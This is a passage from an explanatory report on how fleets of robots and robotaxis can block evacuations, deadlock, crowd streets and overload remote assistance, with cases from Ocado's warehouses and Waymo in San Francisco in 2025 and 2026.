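The robots add 222 seconds (nearly four minutes) to the evacuation when they are side by side, and less than one minute when they are one behind the other. With the Dutch decree's higher flow, the evacuation is faster, but it still takes three times as long with the robots side by side (222 seconds) as without them (74 seconds).

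The simple multiplication probably overestimates the flow through the narrow gap. Gwynne, Kratchman and colleagues (2009) argue in *Questioning the Linear Relationship Between Doorway Width and Achievable Flow Rate* that flow also depends on how the door opens and how people respond to it. The standard hydraulic model, which Arnott (2022) describes, uses an effective width instead of the measured one because people keep a little away from the edges. If they leave 0.15 m on each side, the effective width is 2.1 m for the open exit and 0.5 m for the gap between the robots, so evacuation through the gap takes more than four times as long.

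The example also exaggerates by assuming that everyone reaches the door at once. If the 400 people arrive evenly over five minutes, at 1.33 a second, they get through the 0.8 m gap almost as fast as they arrive, and the last person leaves only about half a minute late. The robots do most harm in a full lecture hall or canteen, where a crowd forms at the door immediately.

### What robots do when the alarm sounds

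A robot can stop where it is, drive to a refuge point, or try to clear the way out. Any of these can work well for a single robot.

Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC* describes a fire-alarm button in the control software for one make of warehouse robot. When a worker presses it, every robot in the zone finishes handling its current item, stops and releases its brakes so that people can push it aside. The button isn't connected to the building's own alarm, so somebody has to remember to press it. A robot that has lost its network connection for several minutes enters the same state automatically. If a fire damages the wireless network, the whole fleet will therefore stop at about the same time, wherever the robots are.

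Releasing the brakes is sensible, because one strong push can then reopen an exit. But someone at the front of the crowd has to know that the robot will roll, and there has to be room to push it. Twenty stopped robots in one aisle may leave no room. After the alarm, staff must also clear an error on each robot separately.

Other makers leave more to the site. MiR's *In case of fire*, a page of guidance for a mobile robot, recommends that a building's contingency plan prevent robots from stopping in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers and first-aid equipment. A planner can check a handful of places along one robot's route, but a plan for thirty robots has to work for every combination of positions they might be in when the alarm goes off.

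The Robotics Middleware Framework (Open-RMF) uses the second option, a refuge point. This open-source software lets robots of different makes share lifts, doors and corridors. Engineers drawing the route map can mark a point as a safe parking spot during an emergency alarm, according to the Open Source Robotics Foundation's handbook on multi-robot systems. When the alarm sounds, a program sends "true" on a message channel called fire_alarm_trigger, and the framework directs every robot to the nearest marked spot. A "false" message ends the emergency. These commands come from the instructions for Open-RMF's *rmf_demos*, a set of simulated buildings.

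Engineers tried the procedure at a public library in Tampines, Singapore. According to RMF@TRL's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* (2022), a simulated robot travelling on its normal lanes went to the nearest safe point, but a robot halfway through scanning a bookshelf could not do so until somebody cancelled its task by hand. This is because the framework hands control to the manufacturer's software during special tasks such as scanning or cleaning, when the robot reports its position but cannot make way for others. The team's plan for the alarm test specified a single robot, and the final on-site test consisted of five runs. That is reasonable for a first trial, but it does not show how ten robots would behave when looking for refuge together.

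If eight robots are on a floor with five parking spots, three have nowhere to go, and sending each robot to the nearest spot may direct several to the same one. Open-RMF's developers have since worked on this. ROS's *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter* lists a "simple parking spot management system" among the changes of November 2024, and Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* describes a reservation service that lets a robot list several acceptable places. In the ordinary-service example in ROS Index's *rmf_reservation_node*, a robot whose only destination is occupied waits where it is until the other robot leaves. During a fire, no robot leaves a refuge until the alarm ends, so a robot waiting this way in a corridor would stay there for the whole evacuation.

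Lifts make the shortage worse. At Tampines, the fire alarm sends the lift to the first floor, where it keeps its doors open and does not respond to robots' requests until somebody restarts its controller. This is good practice for people, but a robot whose free refuge is on another floor cannot reach it, and robots queuing for the lift are left in the lobby, which in many buildings is also the way to the stairs. Each floor therefore needs enough refuge places for every robot that could be there. If ten robots can each visit any of six floors, the building needs 60 places, most of them empty at any time.

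The third option, clearing the route, can produce the worst case in the table, though it sounds the most helpful. In Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs*, Gerkey, speaking for Open-RMF, argues that robots should move to the edges of a corridor during a fire alarm, and that developers must build this in even though it will rarely be needed. But if two robots in the 2.4 m corridor each move to the nearest wall, they can end up opposite one another, leaving 0.8 m between them. A rule that names one wall for all robots would keep 1.6 m open. This costs nothing, but somebody has to choose the wall for the whole corridor.

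Robots can also leave the area. MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* advertises another company's add-on, which makes robots evacuate predefined zones when the alarm sounds. Robots that leave by the same door as people need not delay them much. A robot 0.8 m wide and 1 m long, moving at 1 m per second with a metre of empty floor in front and behind, occupies its part of the doorway for about three seconds, in which 3.6 people could have passed. Ten such robots would delay the crowd by about ten seconds. But a robot that must keep 0.5 m from people stops when the crowd closes in, quite possibly in the doorway. Evacuating the robots works if they go first, and they may have only a few seconds' head start.

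### How robots come to wait for each other forever

Robots can also block a building without triggering an alarm. If two robots, each 0.8 m wide, enter a 1.2 m wide aisle from opposite ends, each detects the other, slows down and stops at its minimum distance. Neither can get past. One of them could reverse, but nothing determines which one should, and if a third robot has followed one of them into the aisle, that one cannot reverse.

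Making the aisle one-way prevents this, and OSRF recommends one-way lanes in tight spaces and at lifts. But one-way lanes can create a longer chain of waiting. For example, four one-way aisles might form a clockwise ring round a block of shelves, each with room for only one robot. Robot A in the north aisle is waiting for the east aisle, B in the east aisle for the south, C in the south aisle for the west, and D in the west aisle for the north. None can move, although all four are driving in the permitted direction. With only three robots in the ring, one aisle would be empty and the robot behind it could always advance.

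Locks can cause the same trouble. In Open-RMF, a mutex group is a set of points and lanes that only one robot may use at a time. In an OSRF example, robots A and B are working in separate rooms, and robot C is waiting outside to enter B's room. All three need the small crossing outside the doors, which is a mutex group. If C gets the crossing first, it cannot enter the room because B is inside, and A and B cannot come out because C holds the crossing. OSRF's remedy is to close the entry lane while the room is occupied, so that C cannot claim the crossing too early.

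Where no lock applies, the robots' fleet managers negotiate by proposing routes, and a separate program picks the best combination. OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that if negotiations keep failing, the robots may reach a real deadlock. It calls a solution at that point "practically assured", because the robots are then standing still and the planning problem has stopped changing. The Tampines team tested a similar situation by sending four simulated robots back and forth through an X-shaped crossing overnight. They found deadlocks, traced some to wrong time estimates and to replies that arrived in the wrong order, and corrected the software until the overnight runs succeeded.

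Negotiation also requires robots that can give way. Some fleets only report where their robots are, and OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* allows at most one such fleet in any shared space, since two would make avoiding deadlock "nearly impossible". A robot in the middle of a special task cannot give way either. Two cleaning robots working towards each other in one corridor could therefore create the situation the rule is meant to prevent, even in a well-planned building.

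Strict locks avoid much of this but make robots wait. In the forum thread *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns* (2025), a developer explains that mutex groups effectively switch off negotiation and send robots through one at a time, and advises using them in hazardous areas and negotiation elsewhere.

### Why keeping every pair apart can stop the whole group

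Better collision avoidance does not remove deadlocks, and it can produce them. The control barrier function from the first section shows how. Suppose that two robots drive straight at each other, each at 1 m per second, and must keep their centres at least 1 m apart. With d as their distance, the margin h is d − 1, and the same rule, again with α at 1 per second, lets them close on each other at no more than h metres per second. A filter that splits the limit equally gives these results:

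- At d = 3 m, each may keep its full speed of 1 m per second.
- At d = 2 m, each slows to 0.5 m per second.
- At d = 1.1 m, each moves at 0.05 m per second.
- At d = 1 m, neither moves.

At the last stage, each robot's task software still requests 1 m per second forwards, and the filter corrects this by 1 m per second backwards. The two cancel, so the robots stay still for as long as the requests stay the same, even though the filter has worked correctly throughout.

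In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) describe a deadlock as a balance of forces on the robots. They proved that deadlocked states always exist and lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the robots are exactly as close as the rule allows. In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) conclude that deadlock occurs to ensure safety when the robots are about to violate it.

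In an open hall, two robots that are slightly out of line can usually slide round each other, because the filter doesn't restrict their sideways motion. The walls of an aisle prevent this, and so can extra robots pushing from other directions. Extra robots also make the analysis much harder. Three robots form 3 pairs, so there are 8 possible patterns of which pairs are at their minimum distance. Five robots form 10 pairs and 1,024 patterns, although geometry rules out many of them. Grover and his colleagues found that the complexity grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. They tested their 2019 method for escaping deadlock on small laboratory robots, and it worked in simulations of two and three robots. These tests don't show whether it would work in a warehouse with hundreds.

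A filter can exclude deadlock if it is designed for the whole group of robots. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) adds a yielding matrix, a table that sets how much each robot gives way to each of the others. The paper derives conditions on that table, and on the robots' basic steering, under which no deadlock can occur, and demonstrates the method in simulation, including with failed robots. Because the table covers the whole fleet, on a site with robots from several makers someone has to get agreement on its values and keep them current.

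Their analysis also shows that, because robots can only brake so hard, no controller tuning can eliminate every violation of the distance rule, so designers need a larger safety margin to absorb what remains. A larger margin reduces the usable width of every corridor, so two robots may no longer be able to pass each other where they previously just fit.

### Adding robots until fewer goods move

Deadlock is the extreme form of congestion, which researchers study as lifelong multi-agent path finding. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which robots move on a grid and, at each discrete time step, stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. No two robots may occupy the same cell or swap cells, and each robot receives a new destination when it reaches its current one. The aim is to maximise throughput, the number of deliveries completed in a given time.

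A fleet's throughput depends on how many robots it has and how freely they can move. Suppose, for illustration, that average speed falls linearly from full speed on an empty floor to zero when robots cover 60% of it. Deliveries then peak at 30% coverage. Going from 30% to 40% takes a third more robots and reduces deliveries by 11%.

Recent simulations show the same general pattern, though the details depend on the planning software. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) compared a simple and a deeper version of its planner in a simulated warehouse. With 200 robots filling 18% of the cells, the warehouse completed just over 5 deliveries per time step, and the deeper version raised throughput by only 2.9%. With 400 robots filling about 37% of the cells, it raised throughput by 9.4%. Its main effect was to reduce the number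 of neighbouring robots trying to enter each other's cells, which fell by 39% at the higher density. At the highest loads tested, warehouse throughput declined and the deeper planner was no longer reliably better.

Other planners also perform worse as the floor gets more crowded. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), one of the strongest existing planners at first matched the new learned method on one test layout, named after the warehouse company Symbotic, but degraded significantly as density rose. *GRAND* (2025) reports that better assignment of tasks to 200 robots cut total conflicts by 20% and peak conflicts by 23%, and that throughput also rose.

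*Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) reports that each stationary robot makes congestion worse for the others. In the study, a run ends and counts as a failure once more than half the robots are stationary. In a warehouse, staff would have to go in at that point.

These results come from simulations in which every robot moves in step, none breaks down and no people are present, so real warehouses probably become congested with fewer robots. The simulations measure deliveries, not safety. Operators have a commercial reason not to exceed the number of robots that maximises deliveries, but that many robots could still block the exits when they all stop.

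### The fires at Ocado's warehouses

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado runs robots on top of a large grid of storage bins. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three of the robots. About 800 staff had left before the first crews arrived, nobody reported an injury, and around 100 firefighters with 15 engines took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Ocado put the damage at less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reports that customers had orders cancelled.

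The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse shows that a collision between robots can force 800 people to leave a building. It is weaker evidence about fleet-level hazards, because the robots failed to keep their distance from each other and Ocado's statement does not explain why. It is not evidence about blocked exits, because the robots were on the grid, not in the corridors that staff used to leave. An earlier fire destroyed Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019, but Sharecast News' *Ocado shares hit after fire at Erith warehouse* attributes it to an electrical fault, so it is even weaker evidence about robots acting together.

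Neither fire is a case of robots blocking an evacuation, and it is not known whether that has ever happened. Fire services investigate how a fire started and how far it spread, and they have little reason to record that someone had to push a delivery robot out of a doorway. The delays in the table above are calculations that have not been tested against any recorded evacuation.

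## Many robots sent to the same place

Robots can also block a street when too many arrive at once, even if all of them are working normally. The known cases all involve cars.

### Why identical software picks the same street

A route planner gives each street a score, usually the expected travel time plus penalties for things such as difficult turns, and returns the route with the lowest total. Two cars with the same map, scoring rule, starting point and destination get the same route. Suppose 50 robotaxis leave a stadium for a railway station, and the planner estimates 9.9 minutes by one street and 10 minutes by another. All 50 take the first street to save six seconds each. Human drivers would spread out more, because some don't know the first street and others dislike its speed bumps.

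The same thing can happen before anyone books a ride, because operators move idle cars towards places where they forecast demand. If 100 idle cars each head for the place with the highest forecast, and that is a concert hall with 40 expected bookings, 60 of them arrive for nothing. A fleet manager can avoid this by subtracting one booking from the forecast each time it sends a car. But it can account only for its own cars, so two companies with similar forecasts may each send 40.

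Every one of these trips is lawful and safe when a car makes it alone, so no car's safety envelope would prevent the crowding.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 that drivers who each choose the best road for themselves can make the whole group slower. In the usual modern version, two roads connect two towns. The first always takes one hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers use it and a full hour if everyone does.

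The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it, and everyone's journey lasts an hour. If half the drivers used each road, half would travel for 60 minutes and half for 30, an average of 45. No other split does better, because the average time in hours is (1 − x) + x², which is lowest at x = ½. But drivers who choose for themselves won't keep to this split, since anyone on the first road could save almost half an hour by switching. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that when delay rises in a straight line with traffic, selfish routing never makes the average journey more than a third longer than the best possible, which is exactly the increase here. When delay rises more steeply, as it does on a road close to capacity, the increase has no upper limit.

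Software that plans each robotaxi's route separately behaves like Pigou's drivers. An operator could instead minimise its fleet's total travel time. If its cars make up a share f of the traffic and all other drivers stay on the second road, the operator does best by moving half its fleet to the first road.

| Operator's share of traffic | Average time, operator's cars | Average time, other drivers | Average time, everyone |
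|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.5 min | 57 min | 57 min |
| 30% | 55.5 min | 51 min | 52 min |
| 60% | 51 min | 42 min | 47 min |
| 100% | 45 min | – | 45 min |

Joint planning helps even a purely self-interested operator, and a monopolist would reach the ideal split. But other drivers gain more than the operator's own passengers, half of whom travel on the slow road. A company with a tenth of the traffic would save its customers a minute and a half on average, but half of them would have a reason to use a competitor.

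### Old traffic data makes a fleet swing between routes

The drivers in Pigou's example know how long each road takes, but a real fleet works from measurements that are minutes old, so it can send every car first to one road and then to the other.

Suppose ten cars a minute reach a fork between two equally long roads. Each road can take six cars a minute, and any excess queues at its entrance. Cars take the road with the shorter reported queue, but the traffic data are five minutes old. At first both roads look clear and every car takes the north road, where the queue grows by four cars a minute. After five minutes, with 20 cars waiting, the data begin to show the queue, and every car switches to the south road. Two minutes later the queues are equal, but the cars keep going south for another five minutes because the data still show a longer queue in the north. By then 28 cars are waiting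 on the south road and none on the north. The swings continue, and the peak queue settles at about 33 cars, a wait of five and a half minutes, while the other road is empty for nearly three minutes at a time. If the cars had alternated between the roads, neither would have had a queue.

The peak is proportional to the delay, so data one minute old would produce a queue of about seven. The peak also depends heavily on how many cars react together. If half the cars follow the data and the rest split evenly, it falls from 33 to 11, and if only a fifth follow the data, no queue forms. A small fleet could therefore run for years without causing a swing and then cause one after it has grown, with no change to its software.

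Fresher data cannot remove the delay completely, because a car that chooses a street ten minutes away will arrive in traffic that nobody has measured yet. But the operator knows where it has sent its own cars, and the planner can prevent most of the swing in traffic by adding them to the forecast before they arrive.

### Fifty cars in a dead end

A dead-end street makes crowding worse because vehicles can't leave by driving through. Suppose one vehicle a minute can turn round at the end of the street. If 50 vehicles arrive evenly over an hour, one every 72 seconds, none has to wait. If all 50 arrive together, the last one leaves after 50 minutes, and the average car takes about 25 minutes to leave. At 7 m per car, a street 150 m long holds about 21 cars in its entry lane, so the other 29 wait in the road outside and block traffic going elsewhere.

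That assumes departing cars have a free lane. If parked cars leave room for only one lane, the first car turns round and meets 49 others facing it. Those 49 would have to reverse out, starting with the last, which may have ordinary traffic behind it. This deadlock would hold up an ambulance for as long as it lasted.

The same calculation applies to a hospital lift. If the lift takes two minutes to move one delivery robot and ten robots arrive together after lunch, the last waits 18 minutes to board, and the lobby is full of robots for most of that time.

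### Routine routing, a prank and false orders

The first known case involved neither crowding nor a malfunction. In October 2021 the San Francisco television station KPIX reported that cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept driving into a dead end on 15th Avenue, turning round and leaving. Residents counted up to 50 on some days. The cars still had safety drivers, who told neighbours that they were just following the car's programming. Waymo said that signs restricting a nearby street to local traffic forced the cars to make a U-turn, and that they were obeying the same rules as any driver. Fifty cars spread over 16 hours is about one every 19 minutes, so the street never filled. It was still a nuisance for residents, because the same software produced the same detour all day.

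In 2025, customers deliberately crowded a street with robotaxis. Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer known for pranks, described how 50 people had each ordered a Waymo at the same moment to what he called the city's longest dead-end street. He compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overload a server with requests that look ordinary one by one. By his account, nobody got in, the cars left after about ten minutes with a small no-show fee for each customer, and Waymo then stopped serving the surrounding two blocks until morning. Within a few minutes, the street had filled with as many cars as had annoyed the residents of 15th Avenue over a whole day. No individual car could have detected the problem, since each had a valid order from a paying customer. Waymo responded by restricting service across an area, which only the fleet manager could do.

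In the third case, on 1 September 2022, false orders sent dozens of human drivers for Yandex Taxi, the largest Russian ride-hailing service, to the same part of western Moscow. They caused a jam on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, one of the city's main avenues. Yandex blamed attackers who had placed bulk orders and said the jam lasted about 40 minutes. Press reports called it a hack of the dispatch system, but it is unclear whether the attackers controlled Yandex's software or only fed it false requests. If they only placed orders, the case resembles Walz's prank, and better passwords and encryption would not have prevented it. Checking whether dozens of simultaneous orders to one place make sense would have worked against both the prank and the Yandex attack.

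### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

The best-documented case began with real demand. More than 100,000 people went to the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026 to watch fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie had encouraged people to walk, cycle or use public transport or ride-hailing services. Many ended up in or near the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. The park has few roads in and out, and the bridge was closed.

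Waymo had reduced its service near the waterfront for the evening and had a representative in the city's emergency centre, according to Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*. Its cars still struggled with the crowds before the fireworks began, and by the end they were stopped in travel lanes and blocking key streets, according to a letter from Lurie quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The jam also trapped the shuttle buses the city had provided.

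When robotaxis all behave the same way, a single stopped car can cause a long queue. According to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), which relays the San Francisco Chronicle, a disabled Waymo stood at the corner of Lake and Arguello streets, and other Waymos lined up behind it instead of driving round it. Human drivers behind them slowly realized the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them one by one, but by then the queue reached far into the Presidio. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that he had seen lines of robotaxis stop behind a confused car at the front on other occasions.

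Waiting also used up the cars' batteries. A robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw power while it stands still. If they draw 4 kW, for example, a car with 8 kWh left could drive roughly 30 km but can wait in traffic for only two hours. A reserve that is ample for an ordinary trip can therefore run out in a long jam, and cars with similar reserves will run flat at about the same time. Each car that ran flat prolonged the jam, which drained the other cars' batteries further. Tow trucks could not get through the congestion to the disabled cars, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

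Waymo's account puts the traffic first. The company blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. It told KQED that many cars drove away once the streets cleared, while others ran out of charge as they idled and needed a tow. In The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), a spokesperson adds that the cars remained fully autonomous throughout. Many people in the area lost mobile-phone service, and ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) quotes the robotaxi-safety expert Phil Koopman on how a lost connection or a shortage of remote assistants could strand cars. That is a plausible contribution, but nobody has shown that either one stopped any cars that night. (Two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks and one caught fire, but those were errors by individual cars.)

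### How many cars, and for how long?

The published counts range from "several" to "dozens":

- Waymo's statement refers to "several" disrupted vehicles, and the company declined to give KQED a number.
- Videos show at least a dozen stationary Waymos, according to NBC News, which ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026) relays.
- A witness told ABC7 San Francisco that he saw about 20 get stuck.
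- KQED captioned a photograph of the only parking area for the show with "more than 30".

These numbers mostly describe different places, so they don't contradict one another. Cars stalled in the parking area, at Lake and Arguello, and on Edie Road, a connecting road in the Presidio. Each count is a minimum for one place, and adding them up could count some cars twice. At least 30 cars were stuck, and probably more, so "several" is an understatement unless Waymo meant only the cars whose batteries ran out, and that number is unknown. Lautier puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at about a thousand cars, so the 30 in the parking area were around 3% of it.

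The reported durations also measure different things. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that some cars stood still for up to 20 minutes before other drivers got out to shout at them. One driver told NBC News that he spent two hours in the Presidio traffic. The New York Times found people who had been stuck behind Waymos for over three hours, according to Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026). The CBS News figure of three to four hours is how long it took to remove some of the disabled cars.

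The Waymos did not cause all of that delay. A woman told KQED that her three-mile trip home from Aquatic Park, east of the Presidio, also took three hours. She said her bus moved less than a block in 45 minutes because drivers ignored traffic laws and nobody was there to stop them. The city's transport agency admitted that its system could not handle the number of visitors.

Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber told city supervisors by email that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less by 9 p.m., twice the share on a busy Saturday of the previous year's Fleet Week, an annual naval festival. That figure shows how bad the traffic was but not what caused it, since the drivers would have been just as slow behind any other cars. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board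 of Supervisors, wants the state to consider keeping Waymos off the streets during major events, but even he called them only one part of a "stew of bad things". Most likely a severe jam would have happened anyway, and the robotaxis made it longer and harder to clear.

### What the city did next

In his letter, Lurie asked the state to require operators to keep disabled cars out of travel lanes, change routes and service areas during emergencies, share live data with cities, and prove in tests that their cars can handle large events. He had to ask because state agencies regulate robotaxis and the city has little authority of its own.

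A supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, had already asked city departments to explain within two weeks how the robotaxis affected buses and emergency crews. Neither the city nor the state appears to have published a count of the stranded cars or a finding on the cause since then. According to Hatlestad (2026), *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Waymo reports stoppages and their length to the California Public Utilities Commission but has had the lengths redacted as confidential. Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and argues for tighter rules in the article, but if the redactions are as she describes, outsiders cannot check Waymo's "several" against its own reports.

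San Francisco expected more than a million visitors for Fleet Week in October 2026. For three days, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., the city kept robotaxis out of a large part of the northern waterfront and the whole of the Presidio (CBS News, *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*). Transport officials based the restrictions on "lessons learned" on 4 July, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* Such a boundary is a simple form of the limits on vehicles per street that a later section covers. It does not reduce demand, though, so passengers may walk to its edge and the cars may crowd there instead. CBS News noted that a boundary was already in place in July.

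### Human drivers with the same app

Drivers who follow a navigation app can crowd together in much the same way. In June 2019, a crash closed part of the main road to Denver's airport, Google Maps suggested a detour along a dirt track, and about a hundred cars followed it. Rain had turned the track to mud, and the first cars to get stuck trapped those behind them. Drivers could see other cars ahead, which probably made the detour look more trustworthy. The Yandex drivers also went where their app sent them, so having a person at the wheel does not reliably prevent crowding.

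The Fleet Week rules let Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis into the area that was closed to robotaxis, although an Uber takes up as much road as a Waymo. The best argument for the distinction is that human drivers overtook the disabled car at Lake and Arguello and the robotaxis did not. A police officer can also wave a human driver on, and a driver whose battery is low can decide to leave early. But human drivers caused plenty of the trouble on 4 July, and the city has published no comparison between an Uber and a robotaxi stuck in the same street. Limiting the total number of hired cars in the area would have been fairer, and possibly more effective, but the city would have needed live data from every company.

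A single operator can also do things that a navigation app cannot. Google can suggest a different route, but it cannot make a driver turn back, and it doesn't know whether the driver followed its last suggestion. A robotaxi operator knows where each connected car is and where it is going, and it can hold cars back before they leave or refuse bookings for a street, as Waymo did after Walz's prank. It can therefore prevent crowding more easily than any group of human drivers. But one mistake by the operator can also affect more cars, because nearly all of them will follow the same wrong instruction, whereas some of the drivers on the way to Denver's airport presumably saw the mud and turned round.

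## Overloaded remote operators and networks

A robotaxi that is unsure how to proceed can request remote assistance from a person, who may confirm that the way is clear or suggest a path. One car's question takes a few seconds to answer, but if hundreds of cars ask at once, most of them have to wait, and some wait in a traffic lane. The radio network that carries the questions can also become overloaded.

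### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also requested confirmation from a remote assistant and stayed stopped until it received an answer.

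Waymo and the city of San Francisco each described the evening in filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), on behalf of its transport, emergency management, fire and police departments. The following sequence comes from these filings, except for the time of the public announcement, which comes from Mission Local (2025).

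| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th streets and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
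| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire in Chinatown, and a Waymo then blocks a further unit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |
| Shortly after 7 p.m. | Waymo announces the suspension |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 p.m. and called again at 5:55 to ask when a team would come. The city did not report whether the delay harmed the patient. The city had twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid Chinatown, but a Waymo completely blocked Grant Avenue there. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

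Between 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, which took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls that day than on an average day, so the hotline calls tied up dispatchers when the service was already short of people. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the streets. According to SFMTA, a similar failure had occurred on 8 June 2025, when five hotline calls lasting 38 minutes brought no effective response and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

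San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. Futurism reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the director of emergency management, said police and firefighters were becoming a "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, admitted that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo said the surge of requests had slowed its responses to both the cars and the hotline.

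### What the stoppage counts measure

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They logged 1,593 stoppage events, which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the rest by hand, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (Its summary of the hearing also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. At most 829 cars made them.)

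Waymo at first refused to publish any of these numbers. A Waymo representative called them trade secrets at a conference in early January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later Waymo published them voluntarily but continued to claim confidentiality for its regular reports.

Waymo argued that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic, because many had causes other than dark signals, such as erratic drivers, heavier traffic, a crowded merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. The company added that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. The objection is fair, since the definition would count a two-minute wait at a merge on any Saturday. But Waymo's regular stoppage reports to the commission are confidential, so the city and the public cannot subtract the number of stops on an ordinary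 Saturday. A car waiting behind a stationary Waymo would also count as unrelated, even if the Waymo in front had stopped at a dark signal.

The city used a different count, merging several calls about the same incident into one. It found 42 incidents with a known location between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one robotaxi, and reports of a fifth mentioned emergency services. In seven, a stopped Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is much too low, because staff in an emergency put their jobs ahead of writing reports. It documented at least four cases in which responders moved a car, whereas Waymo knew of two.

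The number of stops that seriously obstructed somebody is therefore probably well above 42 and well below 1,593. How long the stops lasted matters more, but Waymo has not published that. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. If nearly all the stops lasted only about two minutes, they were mostly an annoyance, but if several hundred lasted half an hour, they would have closed off streets.

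### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's remote staffing for the first time. As of 17 February, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The number on duty during the blackout is unknown.

A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) describes how remote assistants work. They are based in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. No assistant watches a particular car. Each request goes to an available assistant certified for that kind of question, who answers it and returns to the pool. Only a specialised American team handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

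A common pool lets assistants everywhere help one city in trouble, but a blackout in San Francisco can then slow the answers to cars elsewhere. Because assistants need a certificate for each kind of request, some may be idle while others have a queue. The spare sites help if one centre loses its connection, but not during a surge, which reaches every site.

According to the same letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and the cars settle the vast majority of their questions before anybody replies, so those requests cause no delay. At the dark signals, however, the cars would not go without an answer. How often cars ask and what share of their questions stops them are not public. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

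### A queue that takes its customers off the road

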